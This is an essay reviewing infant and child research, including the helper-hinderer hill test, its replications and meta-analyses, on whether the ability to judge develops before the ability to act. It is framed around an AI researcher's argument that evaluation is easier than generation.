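# Does the ability to judge develop before the ability to act? The evidence from infants and children, and what it implies for other minds

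## The claim, and what would count as evidence for it

Evaluative competence is the ability to tell better from worse among outcomes, actions or agents. Agentic competence is the ability to bring about chosen outcomes. Both grow quickly in the first years of life, and developmental psychologists have spent decades studying when the parts of each appear, such as when a baby first prefers one face to another or reaches for a toy, and when a child first calls an act wrong or prepares for a future event. Whether judging as a whole develops before acting as a whole is a broader question. People who write about artificial intelligence have recently raised it, some of whom cite children as evidence that minds in general learn to judge sooner and more easily than they learn to act.

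The claim comes from a 2024 blog post by Beren Millidge, an AI researcher. Writing mainly about AI, Millidge argues that a system's ability to judge outcomes probably holds up better in unfamiliar situations than its ability to produce them. Four of his five arguments draw on machine learning, the handling of uncertainty, complexity theory and adult life. Like a related essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, they address the general question of whether judging is easier than doing. The fifth argument is that in human development, the ability to assess situations for value arises "much earlier", and more robustly, than the ability to steer outcomes. He supports this with the single observation that young children know what they want, and know when things are not going that way, even in new situations, but are much worse at getting what they want.

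Millidge cites no experiment for this, and hardly needs to, since any parent of a two-year-old will agree. But his observation is about wanting, while the infant studies that readers are likely to cite in support of it are about third-party evaluation, which means preferring or judging an agent by how it treated someone else. In the best known of them, the hill test, infants watch one character push a climber up a hill and another push it down, and then choose between the two. The infant gains nothing from either push. A baby could strongly want milk and sleep yet have no attitude to how strangers treat one another. Whether the hill test is sound therefore has no bearing on Millidge's observation, which concerns how well children know their own wants.

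### Five meanings of evaluation

The word "evaluation" covers at least five things in this literature, and the claim fares differently with each.

The most basic kind of judgment is wanting something, and newborns already do. *The Regulation of Energy Intake in Infancy*, a review of research on infant feeding, reports that newborns make more of the facial expressions that go with liking when they taste a sugar solution than when they taste water or something bitter. But newborns can also suck to get milk, so even at birth they have a way to satisfy a want.

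An infant may also tell two kinds of act apart. *Friend or Foe?*, a paper on how young children evaluate human interactions, describes an early experiment by Premack and Premack, who showed 52-week-olds pairs of balls moving on a screen. Some infants watched one ball caress or help another until the infants lost interest. When a ball then hit another, these infants looked longer again. Infants who had grown used to a different unfriendly act did not look longer at the hitting. The infants seem to have sorted the acts into friendly and unfriendly even when the balls moved differently. Sorting is a minimal kind of evaluation, though, because a child can tell triangles from squares without preferring either.

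If an infant prefers one agent to another, that is evidence that the infant cares about the difference between them as well as noticing it. The hill test is designed to detect such a preference. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, an attempt to repeat the test, describes the original result as a preference for the helpful character among 6- and 10-month-olds prompted to choose between two.

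Judging an act right or wrong takes more than preferring or expecting it. *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* separates preferences and expectations from a sense of obligation, and concedes that obligation is very hard to assess in infants and toddlers. An infant might expect equal shares just as it expects a dropped cup to fall, without thinking that the sharer ought to divide things equally.

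The last kind of evaluation is being moved by the judgment, as when a child who thinks it right to share does share. This includes acting, so no experiment could find it in a creature that cannot yet act. Millidge's claim is therefore close to trivially true of wants and cannot be true of being moved. Evidence could decide the claim only for the kinds of evaluation in between.

### A ladder of action, and no common scale

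The ability to act also comes in degrees. The simplest form is contingent movement, as when an infant repeats a kick because it makes a mobile swing. Next, at about four or five months, infants reach for objects. Later they use means to an end, such as pulling a cushion to get the toy on it. Helping requires the child to act on someone else's goal. According to *A Developmental Perspective on the Origins of Morality in Infancy*, most infants help others around their first birthday, for instance by handing back a pen that an adult has dropped and cannot reach.

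Planning over days is much more demanding than this. *Thinking about the future* (Atance, Celebi and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments in which children meet a problem in one place, such as a locked box with no key, and later choose an object to take back to it. In one experiment, 3-year-olds picked the right key if they could choose at once, but only 4-year-olds did so after 15 minutes in another room. In another, children had to work out that a key would open a box of marbles and that the marbles could then be used in a game next door. Only 5-year-olds did better than chance. The delays in these experiments lasted minutes, not days.

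Judging and acting each develop in a rough order, but nothing fixes which stages of one correspond to which stages of the other. There is no common unit for deciding whether preferring a helper is as advanced as reaching for a toy, or as advanced as pulling the cushion. The result therefore depends on which stages we choose to compare. Judging leads by years if we compare wants with planning, but acting leads by years if we compare kicking at a mobile with a grasp of right and wrong.

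Helping shows how this can happen within a single subject. *A Developmental Perspective* argues that infants first help because they want to join in, without judging that helping is good or required, and points out that infants who help on one trial often fail to on the next. If that is correct, children help before they judge helping to be right, the reverse of Millidge's order. Yet the same children may have preferred helpers to hinderers months before. Both orders can hold because "judging" means preferring helpers in one and thinking that helping is right in the other.

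### Matching the tasks

An easy judging task will always seem to come before a hard acting task. A toddler who cries when a tower of blocks falls has recognized that it fell, and minds. To build the tower, the child needs a steady hand, some idea of which block should go under which, and patience when it wobbles. Judgment appears to develop first in this comparison, but only because the acting task is so much harder. Knocking the tower over is an easy acting task, and nobody would take a child's ability to do it as proof that agency develops first.

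An experimenter could also show a child two plans for a tower and ask which will stand. This judgment draws on much of the same knowledge of weight, contact and balance that building does. The child might well manage to build a passable tower by trial and error, shifting blocks when they tip, before being able to pick the sound plan. Or the child might easily recognize a hopeless plan but still be unable to devise a good one. Either ability could develop first, and an experiment could settle which does.

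A fair test therefore holds the content fixed (the same blocks, height and physics) and compares judging a plan with producing one. The experimenter must still score choices against chance, because a child who guesses between two plans will be right half the time, whereas hardly anyone builds a tower by luck. Building also requires the child to use their hands, but an experimenter could get round that by letting the child tell an adult where each block goes.

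### How researchers question infants

Researchers cannot ask a five-month-old in words about two building plans, so they rely on what infants reach for and look at.

In manual choice, the experimenter offers two objects and records which one the infant reaches for. A reach is a fairly natural sign of preference, and the hill test depends on it. But this method cannot detect an evaluation until the infant can reach, even if the infant was able to evaluate earlier.

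Infants can look from birth, so looking can be measured at any age. In preferential looking, the researcher shows the infant two things and times how long it looks at each. Paulus (2022), in *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, cites a study of newborns only hours old, who came to look more at their mother's face than at a stranger's as they spent more time with her. Paulus regards this as the least controversial of the looking methods because its conclusions go little beyond what is measured. He adds that a null result is inconclusive, because the infant may see no difference or may see one and not care. Longer looking also doesn't have to mean liking, since people stare at car crashes.

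Habituation creates a preference where none exists. The researcher repeats an event until the infant's looking time falls to a set level, and then shows something different. If the infant then looks longer, it has noticed the change.

The violation-of-expectation method grew out of habituation and is used to draw stronger conclusions. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) traces it to a 1985 experiment. Infants of 5.5 months first grew used to a screen that swung through 180 degrees like a drawbridge. The experimenters then placed a box in its path. In one test event, the screen stopped at 120 degrees, where it met the hidden box. In the other, it swung through the full 180 degrees, as if the box were gone. The infants looked longer at the full swing, even though it was the movement they had grown used to. The effect disappeared when the box was out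 of the screen's path. This suggests that the infants expected a solid object to stay where it was and block the screen.

Psychologists disagree about how far to trust such inferences. Paulus thinks the field should drop the method because the scenes contain more features than any set of controls can cover, and researchers have to assume that infants attend to the one that matters. Margoni and colleagues reply with experiments that are hard to explain by the scene's appearance alone. In one, 5.5-month-olds looked longer when a tall toy rabbit passed behind a screen with a window and did not appear in the window than when a short rabbit did the same. Other infants first saw two tall rabbits on either side of the screen, which revealed how the trick was done. These infants looked equally long at both events, although the events had not changed.

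*Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) provides the best overall estimate. It pooled 76 studies of how 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months reason about objects and agents. The infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, an effect of 0.29 standard deviations. Visual novelty alone had an effect of 0.24. The response to unexpected events was smaller in older infants, while the response to visual novelty was larger in studies that used full habituation. This difference counts against the view that infants look longer at unexpected events only because those events are visually novel. The evidence for publication bias, in which positive results are published more often than null ones, was mixed, so the true effect may be smaller.

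I would put the main limit for the present question elsewhere.

 

Even a perfect violation-of-expectation result shows only that an infant expected something. Expecting a box to fall is different from wanting it to fall or thinking it would be better if it did, so a further argument is needed before such a result counts as evidence of evaluation.

The ages that these methods yield are also set by a different standard from the ages on a chart of motor development. The *15 Month Online Milestone Checklist*, which the CDC, the US public health agency, publishes for parents, defines a milestone as something that 75% or more of children can do by a given age. A judgment can be dated from a modest difference in a group's average. The studies that Kunin and colleagues pooled had about 25 infants each on average, and a group of that size can look two seconds longer on average at one event even if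 many of the infants show no difference. Comparing the two kinds of age directly is therefore biased toward finding that judgment develops first.

### Lacking an ability and failing to show it

Jean Piaget, whose theory dominated the study of early cognition for much of the twentieth century, observed that infants younger than eight or nine months do not search for an object they have just seen someone hide. He concluded that they could not represent the hidden object. In the 1970s T. G. R. Bower objected that they might simply lack the motor skill to search. According to Margoni and colleagues, Bower's experiments did not hold up under scrutiny, but his objection remained valid, and the drawbridge study was a response to it.

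Psychologists now use the term "task demands" for such obstacles, meaning whatever a test requires beyond the ability it is meant to measure. Task demands also affect tests of AI. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that more demanding test formats lowered language models' scores, most of all for models with fewer parameters and less training data. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) argues that both sides of a comparison should face similar extra demands. The same rule applies when comparing judging with acting in one child. A search test requires a good deal of physical control and a looking test almost none, so part of any gap between the results may come from the difficulty of controlling the arms. That part of the gap would have no implications for minds without arms to control.

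A few experiments come close to testing judgment and action on the same content. *Why do young infants fail to search for hidden objects?* (1990) tested whether 5.5-month-olds could tell whether a search would work. The infants saw a toy either in front of a clear cover or under it. A screen then hid both, and a hand reached behind the screen and came back with the toy. The infants looked longer when the toy had been under the cover, where a direct grasp could not have reached it. Infants do not search for hidden objects until seven or eight months, so on this evidence they recognize an adequate action about two months before they perform one. This is the order Millidge describes, though the infants were judging what would work, not what would be good.

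The evidence on physical support is less clear-cut. Margoni and colleagues report that 4.5-month-olds look longer when a hand releases a box in midair and the box stays put. Yet *Predicting the outcomes of physical events* (2000) found that 2-year-olds fail search tasks that depend on solidity and support. Weak arms cannot explain this, since children that age readily solve the hardest of Piaget's hiding problems. The paper suggests that reaching requires both the knowledge itself and executive control, the ability to use that knowledge to guide action.

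In *Which object is about to fall?*, Krist, Krüger and Buttelmann (2020) gave 105 children aged two to five a similar problem. Two blocks sat on a platform, only one of them properly supported. One block then fell out of sight down a chute, and the child had to fetch it. Children aged three and over searched the correct chute when the blocks were symmetrical, but only 4- and 5-year-olds did so when the blocks were lopsided. Krist and colleagues conclude that children cannot act on these intuitions before they can use them in verbal predictions. If looking longer counts as judging that a block will fall, children can make this judgment more than two years before they can act on it. If they have to say which block will fall, the gap is a year or two at most, since younger children can hardly put a prediction into words, and there may be no gap at all.

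Atance and colleagues used a task that required no physical skill. Children aged 3 to 5 met a toy hippo that loved apples but had none, then spent five minutes in another room. Before going back, some children chose among an apple, a lemon and an orange, others had to name a good fruit to bring, and others had to name a good thing to bring. Children did worse when they had to supply more of the answer themselves, both in a group of 99 and in a second group of 48. The goal, the delay and the correct answer were the same throughout, so this is one of the cleanest comparisons of recognizing and producing an answer in the literature. Some of the gap comes from the format, because a child who guesses among three fruits is right a third of the time, and seeing the apple may remind the child of the answer. Both tasks also concern only the means to an end, since every child had already heard what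 the hippo liked.

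## Experiments in which infants choose between helpful and harmful characters

*Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007) introduced the hill test, the experiment behind most claims that babies can judge others. Later researchers changed the story but kept the design.

### The hill test step by step

The characters were wooden shapes with plastic "googly" eyes, and the stage was a green hill. A red circle, the Climber, moved up a gentle slope to a landing, wiggled, and then tried twice to climb a steeper slope. It got a third of the way up the first time and two-thirds the second. The puppeteers slowed it as it rose and sped it up as it fell back, so it seemed to struggle against gravity. On the third attempt, another shape intervened. In half the events, the Helper came from below and bumped the Climber to the top, where the Climber bounced up and down. In the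 other half, the Hinderer came from above and bumped the Climber down, sending it rolling end over end to the bottom. The Helper was a blue square for some infants and a yellow triangle for others, so a fondness for one shape could not explain the results.

Infants watched the two events in alternation until they habituated, meaning their looking time over three consecutive events fell to less than half of its level over the first three. An experimenter then offered them the Helper and the Hinderer and noted which one they reached for. As precautions, parents in Hamlin's laboratory close their eyes at this point, the experimenter does not know which shape helped, and a touch counts only if the infant is looking at the shape (Hamlin, 2015, *An Eye on Animacy and Intention*).

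All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds chose the Helper. If infants chose at random, the first result would occur once in 4,096 experiments, and a result at least as strong as the second about once in 480. But these groups are too small to show how common the preference is. Twelve out of 12 could occur even if the true rate were about 75%, and Margoni and Surian (2017), in *Infants' Evaluation of Prosocial and Antisocial Agents*, estimate an average of about two infants in three across studies of this kind.

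To test whether infants just like whatever pushes things upward, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed new groups of both ages a red circle that had no eyes and never moved by itself. One shape pushed it smoothly up the hill and another pushed it smoothly down. Infants chose the two shapes equally often, so upward pushing alone does not make a shape attractive. But this control removed the Climber's eyes, struggle and bounce together. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2010), in *Three-month-olds show a negativity bias in their social evaluations*, used the same control with younger infants and acknowledged that they could not determine from it which of the missing features mattered.

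By 6 months, infants seem both to be drawn to the Helper and to avoid the Hinderer. A choice between the two could reflect only one of these tendencies, so the 2007 experiments also compared each with a neutral character that moved on the hill but did not interact with the Climber. Both age groups preferred the Helper to the neutral character and the neutral character to the Hinderer, in each case "at virtually ceiling levels", as Hamlin and colleagues later put it. It remains unknown which tendency is stronger, because reaching for one of two shapes does not show how much an infant prefers it.

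### The dispute over the bounce

Damian Scarf and three colleagues at the University of Otago in New Zealand noticed two physical events in the videos that might explain the infants' choices without any judgment of character. Infants may dislike seeing the Climber collide with the Helper and the Hinderer, and they may enjoy seeing it bounce, which it does only after the Helper's push. On this account, infants choose the Helper because they associate it with the bounce. This also explains the results with the neutral character, which neither collides with the Climber nor makes it bounce, and so should rank between the other two. The control with the lifeless circle does not refute this account, because that circle never bounced.

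Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, tested the idea by changing when the Climber bounced. They showed each of three groups of sixteen 10-month-olds a different version. When the Climber bounced at the top, after the Helper's push, 12 of the 16 infants chose the Helper. When it bounced at the bottom, after the Hinderer's push, 12 chose the Hinderer. When it bounced in both places, the infants split evenly. In a smaller experiment without any bounce, 7 of 8 infants preferred a neutral character to the Helper.

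Scarf and colleagues have good evidence that moving the bounce changed the infants' preference in their version of the show. The probability of so large a difference arising by chance between infants who saw the bounce at the top and those who saw it at the bottom is about 0.01. The reported probability of 0.038 for 12 out of 16 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes only results in the predicted direction. Including equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles it to 0.077, above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

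Hamlin replied that the version by Scarf and colleagues differed from hers in ways that hid the Climber's goal. In the original show, the Climber's pupils were fixed pointing uphill. Scarf and colleagues left the pupils loose, so gravity made the Climber look downhill much of the time. Their Climber also moved up and down at the same fast speed, and kept climbing between the Helper's bumps as if it needed no help. An infant who cannot tell what the Climber is trying to do cannot tell who helped it, and might choose based on the bounce instead. Hamlin concedes that the published methods did not mention the fixed pupils, although they are visible in the online videos.

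She then ran two experiments with 98 infants aged 6 to 11 months. The first used the two laboratories' videos, and the second used new ones in which the Climber either looked uphill and never bounced, or had loose pupils and bounced at the top. The results below include the earlier experiments for comparison.

| Experiment | Climber's pupils | Where the Climber bounced | Infants who chose the Helper |
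|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 6 months | Fixed uphill | Top | 12 of 12 |
| Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 10 months | Fixed uphill | Top | 14 of 16 |
| Scarf and colleagues | Loose | Top | 12 of 16 |
| Scarf and colleagues | Loose | Bottom | 4 of 16 |
| Scarf and colleagues | Loose | Both | 8 of 16 |
| Hamlin, original videos | Fixed uphill | Top | 20 of 24 |
| Hamlin, videos by Scarf's group | Loose | Top | 9 of 24 |
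| Hamlin, new videos | Fixed uphill | Nowhere | 19 of 25 |
| Hamlin, new videos | Loose | Top | 12 of 25 |

The most important result here is that 19 of 25 infants preferred the Helper when both characters collided with the Climber and it never bounced. If infants go only by collisions and bounces, they should have had no preference. In the loose-pupil groups, only 21 of 49 infants chose the Helper, although the Climber bounced at the top every time. That is hard to reconcile with the 12 of 16 that Scarf and colleagues found under similar conditions, so the association account does not fully explain the hill test.

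It is less certain that the infants understood the Climber's goal. When the pupils point uphill, the Helper moves the Climber the way it is looking and the Hinderer moves it the other way. An infant could prefer the Helper because the movement matches the Climber's gaze, without understanding that the Climber wants to reach the top. The evidence for a difference between the two new shows was also modest (p = 0.04). Hamlin excluded 34 infants from the loose-pupil groups but only 19 from the others, about half of them in each case for fussing. Infants also watched the new videos for longer when the Climber looked uphill. The loose-pupil shows may have been duller or harder to follow, although Hamlin found that watching time did not predict an infant's choice.

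Neither laboratory tested a Climber that looks uphill and then bounces at the bottom after the Hinderer has pushed it down. That would set the Climber's goal against the bounce. Even then, a preference for the Hinderer could have two explanations. Infants might like the bounce itself, or they might take it as a sign that the Climber was glad to be back at the bottom.

### Other stories

Shows without a hill avoid some of these problems. Hamlin and Wynn (2011), in *Young infants prefer prosocial to antisocial others*, used animal puppets. In one show, a puppet struggles to open a box with a toy inside. A second puppet helps it lift the lid, and a third jumps on the lid and slams it shut. Kasperbauer (2012), in *Social Evaluations of 7- and 8-Month-Old Infants*, reports that 13 of 18 five-month-olds and 12 of 16 nine-month-olds chose the puppet that helped. In another show, a puppet loses its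 ball, and one character returns it while another runs off with it. Ten of 12 five-month-olds chose the one that returned it.

These shows had a better control than the hill test. A mechanical claw replaced the puppet in need, and the other puppets did the same things to the claw. With the claw, only 11 of 34 infants chose the box-opener and 4 of 12 chose the ball-giver. Scarf and colleagues suspected that striking physical events drove choices in these shows too, but infants in the claw version saw the same lid open and slam and did not favor the opener. The main weakness in this evidence is that Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015) tried and failed to repeat the box result in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*.

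Two further experiments tested whether infants care about what a character means to do. In *Failed Attempts to Help and Harm*, Hamlin (2013) reported that 8-month-olds chose a puppet that tried to help and failed over one that tried to hinder and failed, while 5-month-olds had no preference. The other experiment, described in *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers* (Hamlin, 2013), kept the characters' movements identical. Ten-month-olds saw a puppet repeatedly grasp one toy and ignore another while two onlookers watched. The toys were then behind doors. One onlooker lifted a door so that the puppet could reach the toy it liked, and the other lifted a door to the toy it had avoided. Infants strongly preferred the onlooker who had opened the way to the liked toy. They preferred neither onlooker if both had been away during the grasping and so could not know which toy the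 puppet liked, or if only one toy had been on stage and the puppet had shown no preference.

This test is more demanding than any of the hill experiments, because the two onlookers do not differ in collisions, bounces or direction of gaze. To choose as they did, infants had to keep track of which toy the puppet liked and who had been there to see it. If the result is reliable, a simple association between a character and a pleasant event does not explain it.

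*How Infants and Toddlers React to Antisocial Others* (Hamlin, Wynn and colleagues, 2011) combined the box and ball shows. A puppet helped or hindered another character at the box. The same puppet then lost its ball, and infants chose between a character that returned the ball and one that stole it. According to Kasperbauer, when the ball's owner had been helpful, 12 of 16 infants in each age group, 5 and 8 months, chose the character that returned it. When the owner had been a hinderer, 13 of 16 5-month-olds still chose that character, but 14 of 16 8-month-olds chose the thief. The 8-month-olds seem to have judged the theft by who suffered it. Hamlin has since cited work in which infants as young as 5 months chose as the 8-month-olds did, so the age at which infants begin to make this distinction is unsettled.

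Other laboratories tested whether infants prefer fair characters. Geraci and Surian (2011), in *The Developmental Roots of Fairness*, found that infants of 12 to 18 months preferred a character that shared things equally. Burns and Sommerville (2014), in *"I Pick You"*, had 15-month-olds watch one adult divide toys evenly between two people and another adult give three toys to one person and one to the other. White infants chose the fair adult when both adults were white, but not when the fair adult was Asian and the unfair one white. Both fairness and race affected these infants' choices, and we can't separate the two influences from a single reach.

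Infants make similar choices when characters harm others. *Friend or Foe?* reports an experiment in which one adult comforted a person and harmed an object, while another used the same bodily movements to harm the person and comfort the object. Both 10-month-olds and 29-month-olds preferred the adult who comforted the person. In *Preverbal Infants Affirm Third-Party Interventions That Protect Victims from Aggressors* (2017), Kanakogi and colleagues studied 132 infants aged 6 and 10 months. Six-month-olds who had watched one animated figure attack another preferred a bystander that intervened over one that did not. Only the 10-month-olds considered whether the bystander meant to intervene.

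Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, argue that one accidental feature is unlikely to explain results from shows that used people, puppets and animated shapes, and acts as different as comforting and sharing. The argument is sound against any single physical explanation, such as the bounce, but has less force against the possibility that different features misled infants in different shows, or that researchers published the experiments that worked and shelved the others.

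### What a reach can mean

Researchers agree that a reach expresses a preference but disagree about how much more it shows. In *The Moral Life of Babies*, Bloom (2010) explains that his group recorded reaches because a baby's reach reliably indicates what it wants. The questions experimenters put to the infants reflect different ideas of what the baby is choosing. Hamlin's team asked "Who do you like?", whereas Scarf's team asked whether the infant would like to pick a toy. The infants were too young to understand either question, and the objects they were offered were pieces of foam or wood.

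An infant's lasting preference for one character should show up again in a second choice, but most experiments record only one. Kasperbauer ran a version of the hill test that offered infants up to four choices. All 11 of the 7-month-olds chose the Helper first, and 7 of the 9 who chose again stuck with the same shape. Among the 8-month-olds, 8 of 15 chose the Helper first, and only 3 of the 12 who chose again stuck with their choice. *Stability of infants' preference for prosocial others*, which examines this reliance on single choices, reports that 13 of 20 infants chose the Helper first. A single choice is weak evidence of an attitude toward either character, although switching doesn't necessarily mean that the first choice was random, since a baby who has handled one toy may want to try the other.

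If infants, on average, prefer the Helper when a puppet needs help but not when a claw takes the puppet's place, then their choice depends on what the character did and to whom. That is third-party evaluation, at least in a modest sense, but it falls short of a settled view of the character. In earlier experiments that Woo and colleagues review, infants of 6 to 12 months showed no reliable preference once a character had behaved both well and badly, even if it had mostly behaved well. Infants of 15 to 18 months did favor the better one. An adult can tell a kind colleague who snaps once from a bully, but infants under a year old apparently cannot yet make the equivalent distinction with puppets.

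Tan and Hamlin (2021) write that the mechanisms behind infants' tendency to touch and look at helpers "remain underspecified". Infants might like the Helper, fear the Hinderer, or expect the Helper to be useful to them. In the last case, infants would be choosing out of self-interest, even though they gained nothing from the events on the stage.

The claim that the choice is moral goes back to the 2007 paper. Goldman's *origins of morality puppet show style* quotes its statement that infants' evaluations have "(at least) one crucial component of genuine moral judgements", which is that they don't stem from the infant's own dealings with the characters. Hamlin later went further and described such choices as evidence for an innate moral core. She defines moral evaluation as the ability to identify and dislike those who are uncooperative, unempathetic or unhelpful. By that definition, a baby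 who avoids the Hinderer because of what it did is making a moral evaluation.

The developmental psychologist Audun Dahl rejects the definition. In *A Developmental Perspective on the Origins of Morality in Infancy*, Dahl and Melanie Killen tie morality to obligation, so an infant's preference for the Helper would count as a moral judgment only if the infant also had some idea that the Hinderer should have acted otherwise. Margoni and Surian, who are more sympathetic to the infant research, also leave open whether these preferences resemble the moral evaluations of older children, who can give reasons for theirs.

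This dispute is partly about words, since both sides can accept that infants prefer the Helper because it helped. But some findings also support Dahl's caution on the facts. Hamlin reports that in one experiment, *Not Like Me = Bad*, infants preferred characters who hindered, rather than helped, puppets whose food preferences differed from their own. An adult who approved of harming people for their food preferences would be making a poor moral judgment, if it was a moral judgment at all. The pattern looks more like taking sides, and the 8-month-olds who favored the thief may have been doing the same. Hamlin herself suggests that infants may like the enemy of their enemy.

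*Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) notes that young children who answer in words often judge people more by outcomes than by intentions. If 10-month-olds already go by what a puppet knew and intended, it is odd that children several years older seem not to. The spoken tests may demand too much of children, as with search experiments. Or reaching for a puppet and answering in words may draw on different abilities, in which case infants' reaching is little evidence of when children begin to judge acts right or wrong.

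### Evaluations that infants act on

To guide conduct, evaluation has to lead to more than picking up a shape. Bloom describes a 1-year-old who watched one puppet return a ball and another run away with it. An experimenter put treats in front of both puppets and asked the boy to take one away. According to Hamlin, toddlers under 2 in experiments of this kind took treats mostly from the character that had behaved badly. This is a real action that deprives a puppet of a treat, but the adult told the child to take one, so the child chose only which puppet would lose it.

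In *Third-Party Punishment by Preverbal Infants*, Kanakogi and colleagues (2022) used an eye tracker to let 8-month-olds control events on a screen. When an infant fixed its gaze on one of the figures, a stone fell and crushed that figure. The infants then watched one figure attack another. Afterward they looked more often at the aggressor, which made the stone fall on it. The study included five experiments with 120 infants in total, and three of the experiments were controls designed to rule out other reasons for the shift in gaze. Kanakogi and colleagues concluded that the infants were punishing the aggressor.

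That conclusion requires that the infants learned that their gaze made the stone fall, wanted it to hit the aggressor, and wanted this because of the attack. People also watch characters they consider dangerous, and an eye tracker can't distinguish a wary look from a vengeful one. The controls make simple explanations less likely, but one research group's result with 120 infants is limited evidence for so large a claim. The method is still valuable for comparing judging with acting, because it makes acting almost as easy as watching. If the interpretation is right, infants can act on a third-party evaluation by 8 months when they don't have to use their arms.

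Manual choice cannot offer such a comparison, because reaching for a character already requires some ability to act. Margoni and Surian give 4 months as the youngest age at which infants can show a preference by reaching. Hamlin found the preference for helpers at about 4.5 months, as soon as infants could physically reach. These ages may match only because the method cannot detect a preference before infants can reach. Parents held even the older infants in Hamlin's experiments firmly around the abdomen to steady their reach. With 3-month-olds, Hamlin and colleagues had to measure looking instead of reaching.

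Every infant who passed the hill test by reaching for the Helper could already get hold of an object it wanted. But these infants could not do most of what they watched, since a 6-month-old cannot climb a hill or help someone else climb one. In this narrow sense, they evaluated actions they could not yet perform. The sense is narrow because favoring the Helper takes only a rough idea of what the Climber wants, while helping the Climber also takes strength, balance and a way of getting behind it.

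How infants evaluate help also depends on how well they understand the action. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo, 2023) describes a test of this with 8- and 15-month-olds. A character tried and failed to open a box with a toy in it while two others looked on. The experimenters then swapped the toys between boxes, and each onlooker opened a different box. A child who understands that the character wanted the toy should favor the onlooker who opens the box where the toy is now, while a child who thinks the character just wanted the first box open should favor the other onlooker. The two age groups evaluated the onlookers differently, in keeping with how well children of each age understand means and ends.

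## Replications and pooled estimates

In the original hill test, 26 of 28 infants reached for the Helper. Hardly any later experiments have found a majority that large, and several have found no majority at all. Small samples and selective publication explain much of the difference, but researchers still dispute whether they explain all of it.

### Attempts by single laboratories

Outside Hamlin's group, the positive results come mostly from the show in which a puppet loses its ball. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020) mentions one laboratory that found a preference for the helpful character in children aged one to three, and another that found a weaker preference at 15 to 18 months and none in younger infants. Cowell and Decety used the hill show and found no preference among children aged 12 to 24 months. They were also recording the children's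 brain activity, and Margoni and Surian suggest that the long sessions may have tired or distracted the children. Margoni and Surian also gathered unpublished null results, including two sets from Hamlin's own laboratory.

Salvadori and colleagues, at the Central European University in Budapest, tried twice to repeat the box show with 9-month-olds. In the original, 12 of 16 infants of that age had chosen the puppet that helped open the box. The first team followed the published description as closely as it could, with a lion as the puppet in need and two dogs in colored shirts as the Helper and the Hinderer. Parents kept their eyes closed during the show as well as the choice, so they did not know which puppet had helped. Fifteen of 24 infants chose the Helper, which is well within the range expected by chance (p = 0.31).

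The group then asked Hamlin for advice, and three new experimenters ran the study again with new puppets. They played soft music, put animal stickers on the stage curtain, let the infants get used to the curtain going up and down, and followed Hamlin's script for offering the puppets. The experimenters who performed the show and offered the choice did not know the earlier result until they had finished. This time 12 of 24 infants chose the Helper.

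Hamlin pointed out some remaining differences. In her version, the puppet in need jumped off the box about a second after the Hinderer slammed the lid, paused, and then put its head down, as if it had given up and was unhappy. In Budapest it left the box at once or almost at once, so infants may have thought that the slam threw it off. Such details could matter to a baby, but nobody had listed them as necessary beforehand. No failed replication could count against the original finding if each one could be explained by a newly noticed detail.

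In the two Budapest experiments combined, 27 of 48 infants chose the Helper. If 75% of infants really preferred the Helper, as the original result suggested, a count that low or lower would occur less than 1% of the time. If the true figure were 64%, it would occur about one time in six. The experiments therefore count against a strong preference but not a modest one.

Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone repeated the hill test with 14- to 16-month-olds. They sent Hamlin recordings of a pilot with 24 infants and began the main experiment only after she confirmed that their procedure was close enough to hers. The infants watched animated films that Woo and Hamlin had made. The Climber looked toward the top of the hill as it tried to climb, and it stopped after the final push, without the bounce that Scarf's group had objected to. After three helping and three hindering films, an experimenter offered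 each infant cardboard copies of the Helper and the Hinderer. Sixteen of the 32 infants chose the Helper. The journal had agreed in advance to publish the paper whatever the results.

Schlingloff and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 4.6 in favor of chance, meaning that their data are 4.6 times more probable if infants pick at random than under the alternative hypothesis. If each infant picks at random, the probability that exactly 16 of 32 choose the Helper is about 14%. The alternative hypothesis treated every possible strength of preference as equally likely, from all infants avoiding the Helper to all choosing it. That makes each of the 33 possible results equally likely, at about 3% each, and dividing the first probability by the second gives 4.6. The Bayes factor depends heavily on the alternative hypothesis. A result of 16 out of 32 is overwhelming evidence for chance when the alternative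 is a true rate of 93%, the rate found in the 2007 experiments, but the Bayes factor is only 3.7 when the alternative is 64%.

The infants in this experiment may not have seen enough of the films. Their looking time fell by 22% between the first three films and the last three, whereas Hamlin's usual criterion is a fall of half. However, infants whose attention fell further were no more likely to choose the Helper. Woo and Hamlin had also tried the same films in their own laboratory, where the effect was discovered and the films were designed. In the sample that the Budapest study took as its model, 23 of 32 infants chose the Helper. So did 21 of 32 infants at 8 months and 15 of 32 at 10 months, for a total of 59 of 96, or 61%.

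### Pooling the early experiments

Margoni and Surian's meta-analysis combined 61 results from 26 published and unpublished studies into one estimate, covering 1,244 children aged 4 to 32 months. The studies included helping, fairness, and giving or taking, and in all of them the children chose a character by hand. On average, 68% chose the character that had behaved well, with a 95% interval of 64% to 72%. This share did not change with age.

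About half of the variation in the results was beyond what chance alone would produce, which suggests that the true rate differed between experiments. Based on Margoni and Surian's estimate of how much it differed, the true rate in a new experiment should fall between about 43% and 86%. That range includes 50%, so some versions of the test may produce no preference even though the average is 68%.

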